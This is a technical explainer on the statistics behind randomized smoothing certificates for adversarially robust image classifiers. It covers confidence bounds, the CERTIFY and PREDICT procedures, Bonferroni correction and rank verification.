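# Confidence bounds and multiple-testing correction in randomized smoothing certificates

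## What does a randomized smoothing certificate claim, and why is it only probably true?

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, into a second classifier whose prediction provably stays the same when the input changes by less than a known amount. An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a classifier to return a wrong label. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign.

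Most early defences were heuristic, and attackers broke many of them. A certified defence returns a label with a guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size changes it. The guarantee covers attacks not yet invented, because the proof applies to every perturbation below the stated size. Size here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all coordinates. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 1 could change one colour value from 0 to 1, or a hundred colour values by 0.1 each.

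### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Randomized smoothing starts with a base classifier f, which can be any function from inputs to classes. It makes noisy copies of an input x by adding independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output on these copies. The probability of that class is the top-class probability p_A, and the probability of the next most likely class is the runner-up probability p_B. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "dog" and 6% "wolf", then g returns "dog", with p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.06.

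The label that f returns can flip abruptly between two nearly identical inputs. The label that g returns is harder to flip, because the noise clouds around two nearby inputs mostly overlap, so f produces a similar mix of labels on both. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far this goes. They proved that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

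R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability p and returns the value that the variable falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09, and Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. For the photograph above, with σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.55) ≈ 0.71.

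The proof is short when there are only two classes. Then p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the predicted class stays the same if f still returns it on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. We know only that f returns that class with probability p_A on noisy copies of x, so we have to find the worst f consistent with that fact.

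Think of f as a region of space, the set of inputs that receive the class. The region has mass p_A under the noise around x, and the worst region is the one that loses the most mass when the noise moves by δ. The ratio of the new noise density to the old one rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst region therefore consists of the points that lie furthest back against δ, and it ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In other words, the worst f is a linear classifier. (This is the argument of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis tests.)

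Measured along δ in units of σ, that boundary sits at Φ⁻¹(p_A). Moving the centre of the noise by a distance ‖δ‖ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖/σ, so the class keeps probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, the same argument shows that the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the radius is the distance at which the two expressions are equal. Most papers use the shorter formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is valid for any number of classes because p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A.

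The proof assumes nothing about f beyond the two probabilities, and no larger radius can be proved from those alone. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct an f with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its class. Earlier proofs for the same method gave smaller radii. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 under the name PixelDP, with a proof based on differential privacy, a formalism for hiding the influence of single records in a database. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) obtained a larger radius using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, the radius is about 0.24σ by the PixelDP proof, 0.67σ by the Rényi proof and 0.84σ by Cohen and colleagues' proof.

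### An input where the probability is known

There is one kind of classifier for which all of this can be done on paper. Let f be linear, with a flat boundary between two classes, let x lie at distance 1 from that boundary, and let σ = 0.5. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has to exceed two standard deviations in one direction to carry a copy across. So p_A = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, and R = 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. (For a linear f, smoothing changes nothing: g and f are the same classifier.)

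Underestimating p_A makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, but the certificate is still true. For example, an estimate of 0.95 gives a radius of 0.82. Overestimating p_A breaks the guarantee. An estimate of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, but a perturbation of length 1.1 aimed straight at the boundary changes the label.

A certificate can be true even if p_A is overestimated. Suppose inputs lie on a line, σ = 1, and f returns one class between −0.61 and 0.61 and another class everywhere else. At x = 0 the outer class has probability 0.54, so the theorem gives a radius of only 0.1. But the inner class never has probability above 0.46, wherever the noise is centred, so g returns the outer class everywhere and no perturbation can change its prediction. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that g can be far more robust than its certificate indicates. An overestimate of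 p_A is more likely to make the certificate false the closer f is to the worst case, and for a neural network nobody knows in advance how close it is.

### Why the probability has to come from samples

For a linear f, finding p_A takes one evaluation of Φ. For a neural network, it requires integrating the noise distribution over an irregularly shaped region in a space with one dimension per colour value (150,528 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image). Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) call this integral intractable for deep networks in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes predicting the radius with a second network, still describes sampling as the standard approach.

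Some certificates can be computed without sampling. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that some noise distributions take only a small number of values, so one can run f on all of them and certify with certainty. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by smoothing over the training labels of a linear model, where they can bound the probability analytically. Neither method works for a deep network with Gaussian noise.

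We can estimate p_A by running f on n noisy copies and counting how often each class appears. The count for the top class follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of successes in n independent trials with success probability p_A. The observed frequency is a bad estimate to certify with because it can be too high. In the linear example, suppose that p_A = 0.977 is unknown and n = 100. In about one run out of ten, all 100 copies receive the same class. The observed frequency is then 100%, and the formula returns an infinite radius for an input at distance 1 from the boundary. Any count of 98 or more overestimates p_A and produces a false certificate, which happens in about 60% of runs.

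### Keeping the chance of a false claim small

To fix this, smoothing replaces the observed frequency with a deliberately low estimate. A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample so that, whatever the true probability is, the range contains it with probability at least 1 − α over repeated samples. Smoothing needs only a lower bound L, because only overestimating the true probability p_A can make a certificate false. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes from inverting the binomial distribution. The procedure certifies the radius σΦ⁻¹(L) if L exceeds one half and otherwise abstains. A certificate can be false only if L > p_A, which happens with probability at most α.

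The same reasoning can be framed as a hypothesis test, which is more natural when the radius r is fixed beforehand. The null hypothesis is the unfavourable case, that p_A is at most Φ(r/σ), which is too small for the theorem to yield r. One retains this hypothesis unless the data would be very unlikely under it. The p-value is the largest probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as favourable as the one observed. If the p-value is at most α, one rejects the null hypothesis and issues the certificate.

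Suppose all 100 noisy copies in the linear example receive the same class and α = 0.001. The p-value for each radius is then the required p_A raised to the hundredth power.

| Radius r | p_A required | p-value | Decision | Is g robust at r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.919 | 0.0002 | certify | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 0.026 | refuse | yes |
| 1.1 | 0.986 | 0.25 | refuse | no |

A type-1 error is a false claim of robustness. The test cannot make one at r = 1.1, since even the most favorable possible sample gives a p-value of 0.25. A type-2 error is a failure to certify robustness that exists, as at r = 0.9. For a given number of noisy copies n, lowering one error rate raises the other, and only more copies reduce both. According to Voráček, standard practice fixes α at 0.001 and n at 100,000 and accepts whatever type-2 error rate results.

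More sampling does not fix every refusal. On the line where g returns a single class everywhere, even the exact p_A supports a radius of only 0.1, and the shortfall comes from the theorem. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) notes that certificates are sound but not complete, so a refusal does not prove vulnerability.

### What the probability is about

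In the phrase "certified with 99.9% confidence", which is easy to misread, 99.9% describes how often the sampling procedure avoids a false claim when one repeats it with fresh noise on the same input. The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues holds with probability 1 − α "over the randomness in CERTIFY", their sampling procedure. Only the noise is random, while the input, the base classifier and σ are fixed.

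The 99.9% confidence refers to the random noise drawn to compute a certificate for a given input. A true certificate covers every perturbation inside the radius, not just 99.9% of them, and a false one may fail against an attacker, who needs only one harmful perturbation. The confidence level also applies to each input separately. If it were an average over inputs, a few fragile images could fail constantly while the rest made up for them. (Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a guarantee of that weaker kind, which requires much less computation.) Once the noise is drawn, a particular certificate is either true or false, and as Voráček stresses, a confidence interval offers no after-the-fact guarantee for any single estimate.

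The certificate also concerns g, the ideal smoothed classifier, which nobody can run. Finding a nearby input where a batch of noisy runs favours another class is not enough to refute the certificate, because that majority may be a sampling accident. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) raises this objection against a reported attack on smoothing certificates, because the attack took the most frequent class among the noisy runs as the output of g without a confidence bound.

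### Several claims at once

Certification often involves several claims, each with its own chance of error. A procedure that bounds p_A from below and p_B from above makes two claims about the same input, and someone who certifies a thousand images makes a thousand. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one claim in such a set is false. If each of a thousand certificates has a 0.1% chance of being false, and the noise is sampled independently for each image, that rate is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

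To control it, write E₁, …, E_m for the events that the first, second and so on up to the m-th claim is false. The union bound is the inequality

P(E₁ or … or E_m) ≤ P(E₁) + … + P(E_m).

The inequality holds because the sum on the right counts each outcome once for every claim that is false in it, so it counts every outcome with a false claim at least once. The Bonferroni correction runs each of the m tests at level α/m instead of α. Each term in the sum is then at most α/m, so the family-wise error rate is at most α. For the thousand images, a family-wise rate of 0.1% requires a failure probability of one in a million for each image.

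Nothing in the derivation requires the claims to be independent. That is convenient for smoothing, where the counts for all the classes come from the same noisy copies and a surplus in one is a deficit in another. Both of the 2018 papers relied on it. Li and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to one-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals. Lecuyer and colleagues bounded the average score of every one of k classes from both sides, which makes 2k claims, and their version based on Hoeffding's inequality (a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value) allows each average an error of

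√(ln(2k/α) / (2n)).

The margin depends on the number of claims only through a logarithm. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, it is 0.014 for a single class, 0.017 for ten and 0.023 for a thousand. Whether the wider margin is worthwhile depends on who relies on the result. A user who acts on the certificate for one image needs α to hold only for that image. Claiming that all thousand certificates are true requires the Bonferroni correction or Holm's stepwise version of it, which controls the same error rate and never rejects fewer hypotheses.

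## How do sampled predictions become a certified radius?

CERTIFY, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, uses two separate batches of noisy copies, of sizes n₀ and n. Their usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every class.
2. Take the class with the most votes as the guess, ĉ.
3. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and count the votes again.
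4. From the number of fresh votes for ĉ, compute a lower bound L on the probability that f returns ĉ, at confidence level 1 − α.
5. If L is above 1/2, return the class ĉ and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

After step 2 the problem no longer involves many classes. Each fresh copy either votes for ĉ or doesn't, so the number of votes for ĉ follows a binomial distribution, however the other votes split. CERTIFY assigns all the remaining probability, 1 − L, to a single runner-up. Cohen and colleagues found this reasonably close to the truth for their networks, where the votes that miss the top class tend to go to one other class. (The alternative is a separate bound on p_B.)

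A bare majority is not enough to avoid abstention. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound exceeds 1/2 only if ĉ receives at least 50,490 votes. A count of 50,400 is a majority, but a class whose true probability is exactly one half gets at least that many votes in more than one run in 200, which exceeds the allowed failure rate of one in 1,000. Versions of the code differ slightly when the bound is exactly 0.5. A PyTorch implementation on GitHub abstains only if the bound is below 0.5, so at exactly 0.5 it returns a class with radius zero, which guarantees no robustness.

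Step 3 takes nearly all the computation. On one graphics card, the procedure took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, which has larger pictures in a thousand classes. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, which would take about 15 hours at that rate.

### Inverting the binomial distribution

Step 4 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose ĉ receives k of the n fresh votes, and write Bin(n, p) for a binomial count with n trials and success probability p. For any candidate value p, we can compute the probability that a class with that probability would receive k votes or more. If the result is α or less, the candidate is too small to account for the count, and we discard it. The bound is the lower end of what remains:

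L = inf { p : P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) > α }.

When k > 0, the probability in this definition rises continuously from 0 to 1 as p does, so L is the value of p at which the probability equals α. If k = 0, then L = 0. If all n votes go to ĉ, the equation is Lⁿ = α, so L = α^(1/n).

In general the equation has no closed solution, but it can be rewritten in terms of the beta distribution, whose quantiles every statistics library computes. Draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The number of them that fall at or below p follows Bin(n, p). At least k of them do so exactly when the k-th smallest is at or below p, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. So P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) is the cumulative distribution function of that beta distribution at p, and

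L = the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1).

The source code of the R function *prop cint* computes its lower limit in this way.

Cohen and colleagues used the Python statistics library statsmodels and give the call as `proportion_confint(k, n, alpha=2*alpha, method="beta")[0]`. They double α because the routine returns a two-sided interval by default, and its "beta" method puts half of the requested error in each tail. Requesting 2α therefore leaves an error of α for the lower limit. The final `[0]` selects the lower limit, which is the only one CERTIFY needs.

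A programmer who passes α instead of 2α gets a valid bound that is a little too low. Newer versions of statsmodels have an option for one-sided intervals, and anyone who selects it and still doubles α also doubles the chance of a false certificate. Leaving out the method is worse than either mistake, because the default is a normal approximation, which estimates the spread of the votes from the votes themselves. When every copy votes for the same class, the estimated spread is zero, the lower limit is 1, and the certified radius is infinite.

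### 99,000 votes out of 100,000

Suppose that ĉ receives 99,000 of the 100,000 fresh votes. If its true probability were 0.9895, it would receive at least 99,000 votes in about 6% of runs, so 0.9895 can't be ruled out. If the probability were 0.988, this would happen in fewer than one run in a hundred million. The lower bound L is the probability at which the chance is exactly one in a thousand, which here is 0.98899.

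The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(0.98899) ≈ 2.290σ. Treating the observed frequency of 0.99 as the true probability would give 2.326σ, so the guarantee reduces the radius by 0.036σ, or about 1.6%. With σ = 0.5, the two radii are 1.145 and 1.163. Passing α instead of 2α to the two-sided routine would lower the radius by another 0.002σ.

### Why the guarantee holds

Cohen and colleagues state the guarantee as their Proposition 2. With probability at least 1 − α over the noise that CERTIFY draws, if CERTIFY returns a class ĉ and a radius R, then g returns ĉ at every point less than R away from x. The proof needs one fact about the Clopper-Pearson bound, that L exceeds the true probability with probability at most α.

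For a fixed true probability p, let k* be the smallest count for which P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k*) ≤ α. If the observed count k gives a lower bound above p, then p was among the discarded candidates, so P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) ≤ α and k is at least k*. A count that high occurs with probability at most α, so the bound exceeds p with probability at most α. For p = 0.99 and n = 100,000, this happens only if the class receives about 99,100 votes or more, roughly three standard deviations above the expected 99,000.

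The failure probability is usually slightly below α because counts are whole numbers, so the tail probability cannot equal α exactly for every p. According to Voráček, no deterministic interval is shorter, but an interval that uses extra randomness can be.

Let p_c be the probability that f returns class c on a noisy copy of x, and suppose the guess in step 2 was c. The fresh copies are independent of the copies that produced the guess, so the number of fresh votes for c follows Bin(n, p_c), as it would if c had been chosen in advance. Therefore L ≤ p_c with probability at least 1 − α.

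Suppose L ≤ p_c and CERTIFY does not abstain. Then 1/2 < L ≤ p_c. The class probabilities sum to 1, so no other class can also be above 1/2. Therefore g returns c at x, and p_c is the top-class probability p_A. The radius that CERTIFY returns, σΦ⁻¹(L), is then no larger than the radius that the theorem guarantees, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the certificate is true.

A false certificate therefore requires L > p_c, and for each possible guess c that has probability at most α. Averaging over the guesses gives

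P(false certificate) ≤ Σ P(ĉ = c) · P(L > p_c given ĉ = c) ≤ α · Σ P(ĉ = c) = α,

where the sums run over all classes.

When the bound fails, it usually fails by very little. With p_A = 0.99, the radius in a failed run exceeds the provable radius by a few thousandths of σ on average. The chance of a false certificate is still at most α, but the small excess suggests that most false certificates would be false only for perturbations very near the stated radius.

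### A wrong guess leads to abstention

The proof does not split α between a wrong guess in step 2 and a failed bound in step 4, because a wrong guess causes a false certificate only if the bound also fails. If c is not the top class, then p_c is at most 1/2, and CERTIFY returns c only if L > 1/2. If it does, L exceeds p_c, and α already covers that failure of the bound. Any rule can supply the guess, even a bad one, as long as it does not use the fresh copies.

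A badly wrong guess is less likely to be certified than the α in the proof indicates. If ĉ has probability 0.3, its expected count is 30,000 votes, but certification requires 50,490. It never gets that many in practice, so CERTIFY abstains.

If the majority among the n₀ = 100 copies is the wrong class, CERTIFY abstains and loses a certificate it could have issued. With two classes and p_A = 0.6, this happens in about 2% of runs, and the lost radius is about 0.24σ. With p_A = 0.9, a wrong guess is too rare to matter. At p_A = 0.51, the guess is wrong in about 42% of runs, although 100,000 votes would nearly always suffice to certify the correct class. The lost radius is then only about 0.013σ, so the small n₀ does little harm. Cohen and colleagues justify the small n₀ by observing that f tends to put most of its weight on the top class.

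### Why the estimate needs fresh copies

The proof requires the number of votes for c to follow Bin(n, p_c). This condition fails if we skip steps 1 and 2, draw 100,000 copies once, take the class with the most votes as c, and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to its count. If c was chosen because it had the most votes, its count tends to be too high. In a two-way vote, for example, the winner never has fewer than half the votes, while a binomial count often does.

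Using the same noisy copies to choose the class and certify it raises the error rate most when two classes each have probability close to one half. Suppose f is linear and x lies almost exactly on the boundary. Practically any perturbation towards the other side then changes the label, so any certificate is false unless its radius is too small to matter. A class chosen in advance reaches the required 50,490 votes with probability 0.00098, just under α. If the same copies also choose the class, a certificate is issued whenever either class reaches 50,490. Only one class can do so at a time, so the two probabilities add up to 0.00196, almost 2α.

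The excess shrinks quickly as p_A moves away from one half. At p_A = 0.501, the runner-up reaches 50,490 votes in about one run in 10,000, so the total error is at most about 0.0011. At p_A = 0.505, the runner-up contributes less than one in a billion. Reusing the copies would make no measurable difference for an input that f classifies consistently under noise. But nobody knows p_A in advance, and a guarantee for each input must also hold when p_A is near one half.

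The error is at most 2α regardless of the number of classes. For a class with p_c at or below one half, the chance of reaching the certification threshold is a convex function of p_c that rises from zero at p_c = 0 to at most α at p_c = 1/2, so it is at most 2p_cα. A class with p_c above one half contributes at most α, which is less than 2p_cα. The probabilities p_c sum to 1, so the total is at most 2α.

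One could therefore reuse the copies safely by computing the bound at α/2. In the example with 99,000 votes, this would lower the radius from 2.290σ to 2.288σ and save 100 of the 100,100 evaluations. Both choices are sound, and the difference hardly matters at this sample size. It would matter more with a total budget of a few hundred copies, because setting aside 100 for the guess would use a large share of them.

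### Earlier bounds, and the price of Hoeffding's inequality

The 2018 papers used fewer copies and some looser bounds on the sampling error. Lecuyer and colleagues mostly bounded averages of the scores, between 0 and 1, that a network assigns to the classes. These scores are not vote counts, so there is no binomial distribution to invert. As an alternative to Hoeffding's inequality, they used an empirical Bernstein bound, which also accounts for how much the scores vary.

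In an appendix, they replaced the scores with votes, giving 1 to the highest-scoring class and 0 to the rest, and switched to a Clopper-Pearson interval. This certified more of the test images. They attribute the gain both to the tighter interval and to the votes, which push the classes' averages further apart, so the gain does not isolate the effect of the interval. The voting version was slightly less accurate under actual attacks.

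Their sample sizes were small by later standards. They found that about 300 copies were typically enough to certify a prediction, which took 0.42 seconds per image, and that 25 were enough to pick a label. With 300 copies, ten classes and a 95% confidence level, their Hoeffding margin is 0.10 on each side of every average. This margin is adequate when one class is far ahead and a small radius is enough, but it rules out any radius that requires a probability close to 1.

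Li and colleagues' published algorithm uses the observed frequencies without allowing for sampling error. They acknowledge in the text that the result needs adjustment, and their experiments use 95% Clopper-Pearson limits with 100 copies per image. Even if all 100 copies agree, the lower limit is only 0.970 before any correction for multiple claims. CERTIFY uses the same kind of interval, but with a thousand times as many copies and a failure probability 50 times smaller.

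For vote counts there is no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality, and it can be expensive. A one-sided Hoeffding bound on a single class subtracts a margin of

√(ln(1/α) / (2n))

from the observed frequency. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 the margin is 0.0059, whatever the count. The table applies both bounds to the same votes, with radii in units of σ.

| Votes for ĉ | Clopper-Pearson margin | Hoeffding margin | Radius from observed frequency | Clopper-Pearson radius | Hoeffding radius |
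|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0059 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 99,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2.15 |
| 99,900 | 0.0003 | 0.0059 | 3.09 | 3.00 | 2.46 |

At 60,000 votes, the choice of bound hardly affects the certified radius. At 99,000 votes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius 0.18σ smaller than the observed frequency would, a reduction about five times as large as with the Clopper-Pearson bound. At 99,900 votes, the reduction with Hoeffding's inequality is 0.63σ.

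The variance of a single vote is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as p approaches 1. Hoeffding's margin covers the worst case whatever the value of p, while the Clopper-Pearson margin shrinks with the variance. Voráček gives the approximate size of the Clopper-Pearson margin as proportional to √(p(1 − p) ln(1/α) / n) when np(1 − p) is large, falling to the order of ln(1/α)/n when only a few votes go to other classes.

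The other effect comes from the radius formula. Φ⁻¹ is much steeper near 1 than around one half, so the same error in the probability changes the radius far more when the probability is high. Lowering the probability by 0.001 shortens the radius by 0.003σ at 0.6, by 0.036σ at 0.99 and by 0.21σ at 0.999. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore loosest for the inputs with the largest certificates, where the radius is most sensitive to error. At an observed frequency of 0.99, it would need about 3.4 million copies to match the radius that Clopper-Pearson gives with 100,000.

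The empirical Bernstein bound avoids most of this loss because it uses the observed variance. Its standard form gives a radius of about 2.28σ for 99,000 votes, close to the Clopper-Pearson value of 2.29σ. Binomial inversion is unavailable for averaged scores. For these, the empirical Bernstein bound is the better of Lecuyer and colleagues' two options when the scores vary little and there are enough copies.

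## When is it safe to return a label without a radius?

Often a user needs only a label. It takes far fewer noisy copies to find the class that f returns most often than to bound that class's probability tightly enough for a useful radius. Cohen and colleagues have a separate procedure for this case, PREDICT:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes, and write n_A and n_B for their counts.
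3. Test the hypothesis that each of these n_A + n_B votes was equally likely to go to either class, using a two-sided binomial test.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

When n_A is larger than n_B, the p-value is

2 · P(Bin(n_A + n_B, 1/2) ≥ n_A).

Let n = 100 and α = 0.001, and suppose the leading class gets 60 votes, the runner-up 30, and other classes the remaining 10. If each of the 90 votes for the top two classes were equally likely to go to either one, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.0021. This p-value is above α, so PREDICT abstains. With 90 combined votes, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it gets at least 61 of them. At 61 against 29, the p-value is just under 0.001.

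Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, with probability at least 1 − α over the sampled noise, PREDICT either abstains or returns g(x), the ideal smoothed classifier's label for x. That label can still be wrong, and if g mislabels an image, PREDICT will usually return the same wrong label.

PREDICT can return a label even when the leading class lacks a majority. For example, if the leading class gets 40 votes, the runner-up gets 12, and the other 48 are scattered over many classes, the p-value is 0.00013 and PREDICT returns the leading class. CERTIFY would abstain on the same votes because it requires a majority.

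### Why the number of classes does not matter

PREDICT chooses which two classes to compare after seeing the votes. Even with a thousand classes, it needs no correction for the other comparisons it could have made, as Hung and Fithian (2016) proved in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*. Their example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump led with 276 votes, Ted Cruz had 214, and eleven other answers shared the rest. Although a leader's count tends to be too high, an ordinary two-sided test on the 490 votes for Trump and Cruz (p = 0.006) is enough to conclude that Trump had the most support.

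The argument starts from the fact that only one class can win a given vote, if a random draw settles ties. Suppose that any class j other than the true top class, when it wins, passes the test with probability at most α. Then

P(wrong label) = Σ P(j wins) · P(j passes, given that j wins) ≤ α · Σ P(j wins) ≤ α,

where the sums run over all classes except the true top class. Adding classes divides the same total probability of winning among more of them. A Bonferroni correction is for running many tests, and PREDICT runs one.

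Declaring j the most likely class requires rejecting, for every rival, the hypothesis that the rival is at least as likely as j. If j is not the top class, at least one of these hypotheses is true, so a false declaration requires rejecting a true hypothesis, which a valid test rarely does. More rivals make a false declaration harder because there are more hypotheses to reject. Hung and Fithian show that the comparison with the runner-up has the largest p-value, so if j passes that one, it passes them all.

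The test has to be two-sided because it uses the same votes that determined the winner. When two classes are equally likely, this reuse doubles the chance of a false claim, as reusing the copies in CERTIFY does. The two-sided test corrects for this by doubling the p-value.

The required lead also depends on the vote counts. Hung and Fithian compare their test with an older method by Gupta and Nagel, whose threshold depends only on the number of votes and classes. At n = 100 and α = 0.001, the older method requires a lead of roughly 31 votes, so it would abstain if the top two classes had 40 and 12 votes. In a simulated poll of 50 people, with one candidate at 30% and nine others sharing the rest equally, the newer test identified the leader about 30% of the time and the older one about 10%.

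The comparison with the runner-up is not valid for every kind of data. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five normally distributed measurements, one of them much noisier than the rest. The noisy one has the highest mean but can easily come out low, and the test then compares two precise measurements that both have lower means. At a nominal level of 5%, it declares a false winner at least 34% of the time. Vote counts from a common set of noisy copies do not have this problem. Averages of class scores, which Lecuyer and colleagues used, can have unequal variances, so the theorem for votes does not cover them.

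### The disputed step in the proof

Cohen and colleagues write the probability of a wrong label as the probability that a wrong class leads times the probability that PREDICT does not abstain, given that one does. They bound the first factor by 1 and cite Hung and Fithian for the claim that the second is "exactly α".

The proof only needs the second factor to be at most α, and "exactly α" is too strong. Hung and Fithian get an exact level by adding randomness at the rejection threshold, which PREDICT does not do. The level is also a worst case. In a two-way vote with n = 100 and α = 0.001, the second factor is about 0.0009 when the classes are almost equally likely and about 0.000002 when p_A = 0.6.

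Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, disputes two of Hung and Fithian's claims. One is that with k classes the test could run at the more permissive level kα/(k − 1). In Sood's counterexample, two groups have equal means and all the others are too far behind to win. Declaring either of the two the best is an error, and the ordinary test already does so with probability α, so a more permissive test would have an error rate above α. This objection doesn't affect PREDICT, which runs at level α.

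The other objection, about ties, bears directly on the proof. Sood simulates three independent binomial counts, each with four trials and success probability one half. When all three counts are equal, a random draw picks the first as the winner only a third of the time. Hung and Fithian's p-value for comparing the first count with the second does not account for this, and in the simulations where the first count wins, the error rate exceeds the nominal 10%.

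This example shows that a step in the proof fails when the data contain ties. It does not show that PREDICT's error exceeds α, because the example's test compares the winner with one fixed rival, while PREDICT requires a significant lead over the runner-up, whichever class that is. PREDICT also abstains whenever there is a tie for first place.

For vote counts, we can prove the unconditional guarantee without the disputed step. Let a be the true top class and j any other class. We fix the total votes s for a and j, and the vote count of each remaining class, with M the largest of those counts. Then only the split of the s votes between a and j is random. In the worst case, each of these votes is equally likely to go to a or j.

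- **If M is less than s/2,** then j leads whenever it gets more than half of the s votes. Counting an even split as half a win, this has probability exactly 1/2. PREDICT returns j only if j's lead over a is significant, which has probability at most α/2. So the probability of returning j is at most α times its probability of winning.
- **If M is at least s/2,** then j also needs a significant lead over the class with M votes. Let r be the smallest count that gives j both leads. In a fair vote of r + M, the probability of r or more is at most α/2. By symmetry, the probability of more than M is 1 minus that same number, so the ratio of the two is at most α/(2 − α), which is below α. The actual total s is no larger than r + M, and a smaller total only lowers the ratio. Again the probability of returning j is at most α times its probability of winning.

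The last step is to sum over all the wrong classes. At most one class can be the sole leader in any run, and the only ties the argument counts are two-way ties with a, at half weight. The winning probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and PREDICT returns a wrong label with probability at most α. The sum excludes three-way ties, the source of Sood's objection.

The same argument supports the conditional claim if ties are settled at random, but the claim can fail otherwise. For example, with two almost equally likely classes, n = 2 and α = 0.5, PREDICT returns a label whenever both votes agree, and that label is wrong in a quarter of all runs. If ties are settled at random, the wrong class wins half the time, and the conditional error is 0.5, as claimed. If the code always gives ties to the class listed first, and that class is the right one, the wrong class wins only when it gets both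 votes. The conditional error is then 1, although the unconditional error is still a quarter.

### How often PREDICT abstains

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. They used the top class among 100,000 noisy copies as a stand-in for g's label.

| Noisy copies | Correct label | Incorrect label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
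| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

(One sentence in their appendix gives 4% as the abstention rate for 10,000 copies, but the table and the main text both give 1%.)

Nearly all the incorrect labels were g's own mistakes. The share of images on which PREDICT disagreed with g rounds to zero at every sample size. This is a weak check of the guarantee, because a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the most that α allows, would also round to zero.

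Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 lowers the abstention rate by 11 percentage points. Four of those points become correct labels and seven become incorrect ones, so g misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained at n = 100. Cohen and colleagues conclude that using only 100 copies reduces accuracy little in practice. A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000.

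The abstention rate falls by a factor of three to four for each tenfold increase in n. In a two-way vote, PREDICT returns a label about half the time once n reaches roughly 11/(p_A − p_B)², which is about 270 copies for a 60–40 split, 1,100 for 55–45 and 27,000 for 51–49. With ten times as many copies, PREDICT can therefore detect a gap about 3.2 times smaller. The ImageNet abstention rates fit this if the gaps near zero are spread fairly evenly across images.

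### Attacks inside the certified radius

A deployed system votes on a finite number of noisy copies, so a correct certificate for g does not guarantee that the system returns a label. The top-class probability can fall to just above one half inside the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this to make PREDICT abstain often.

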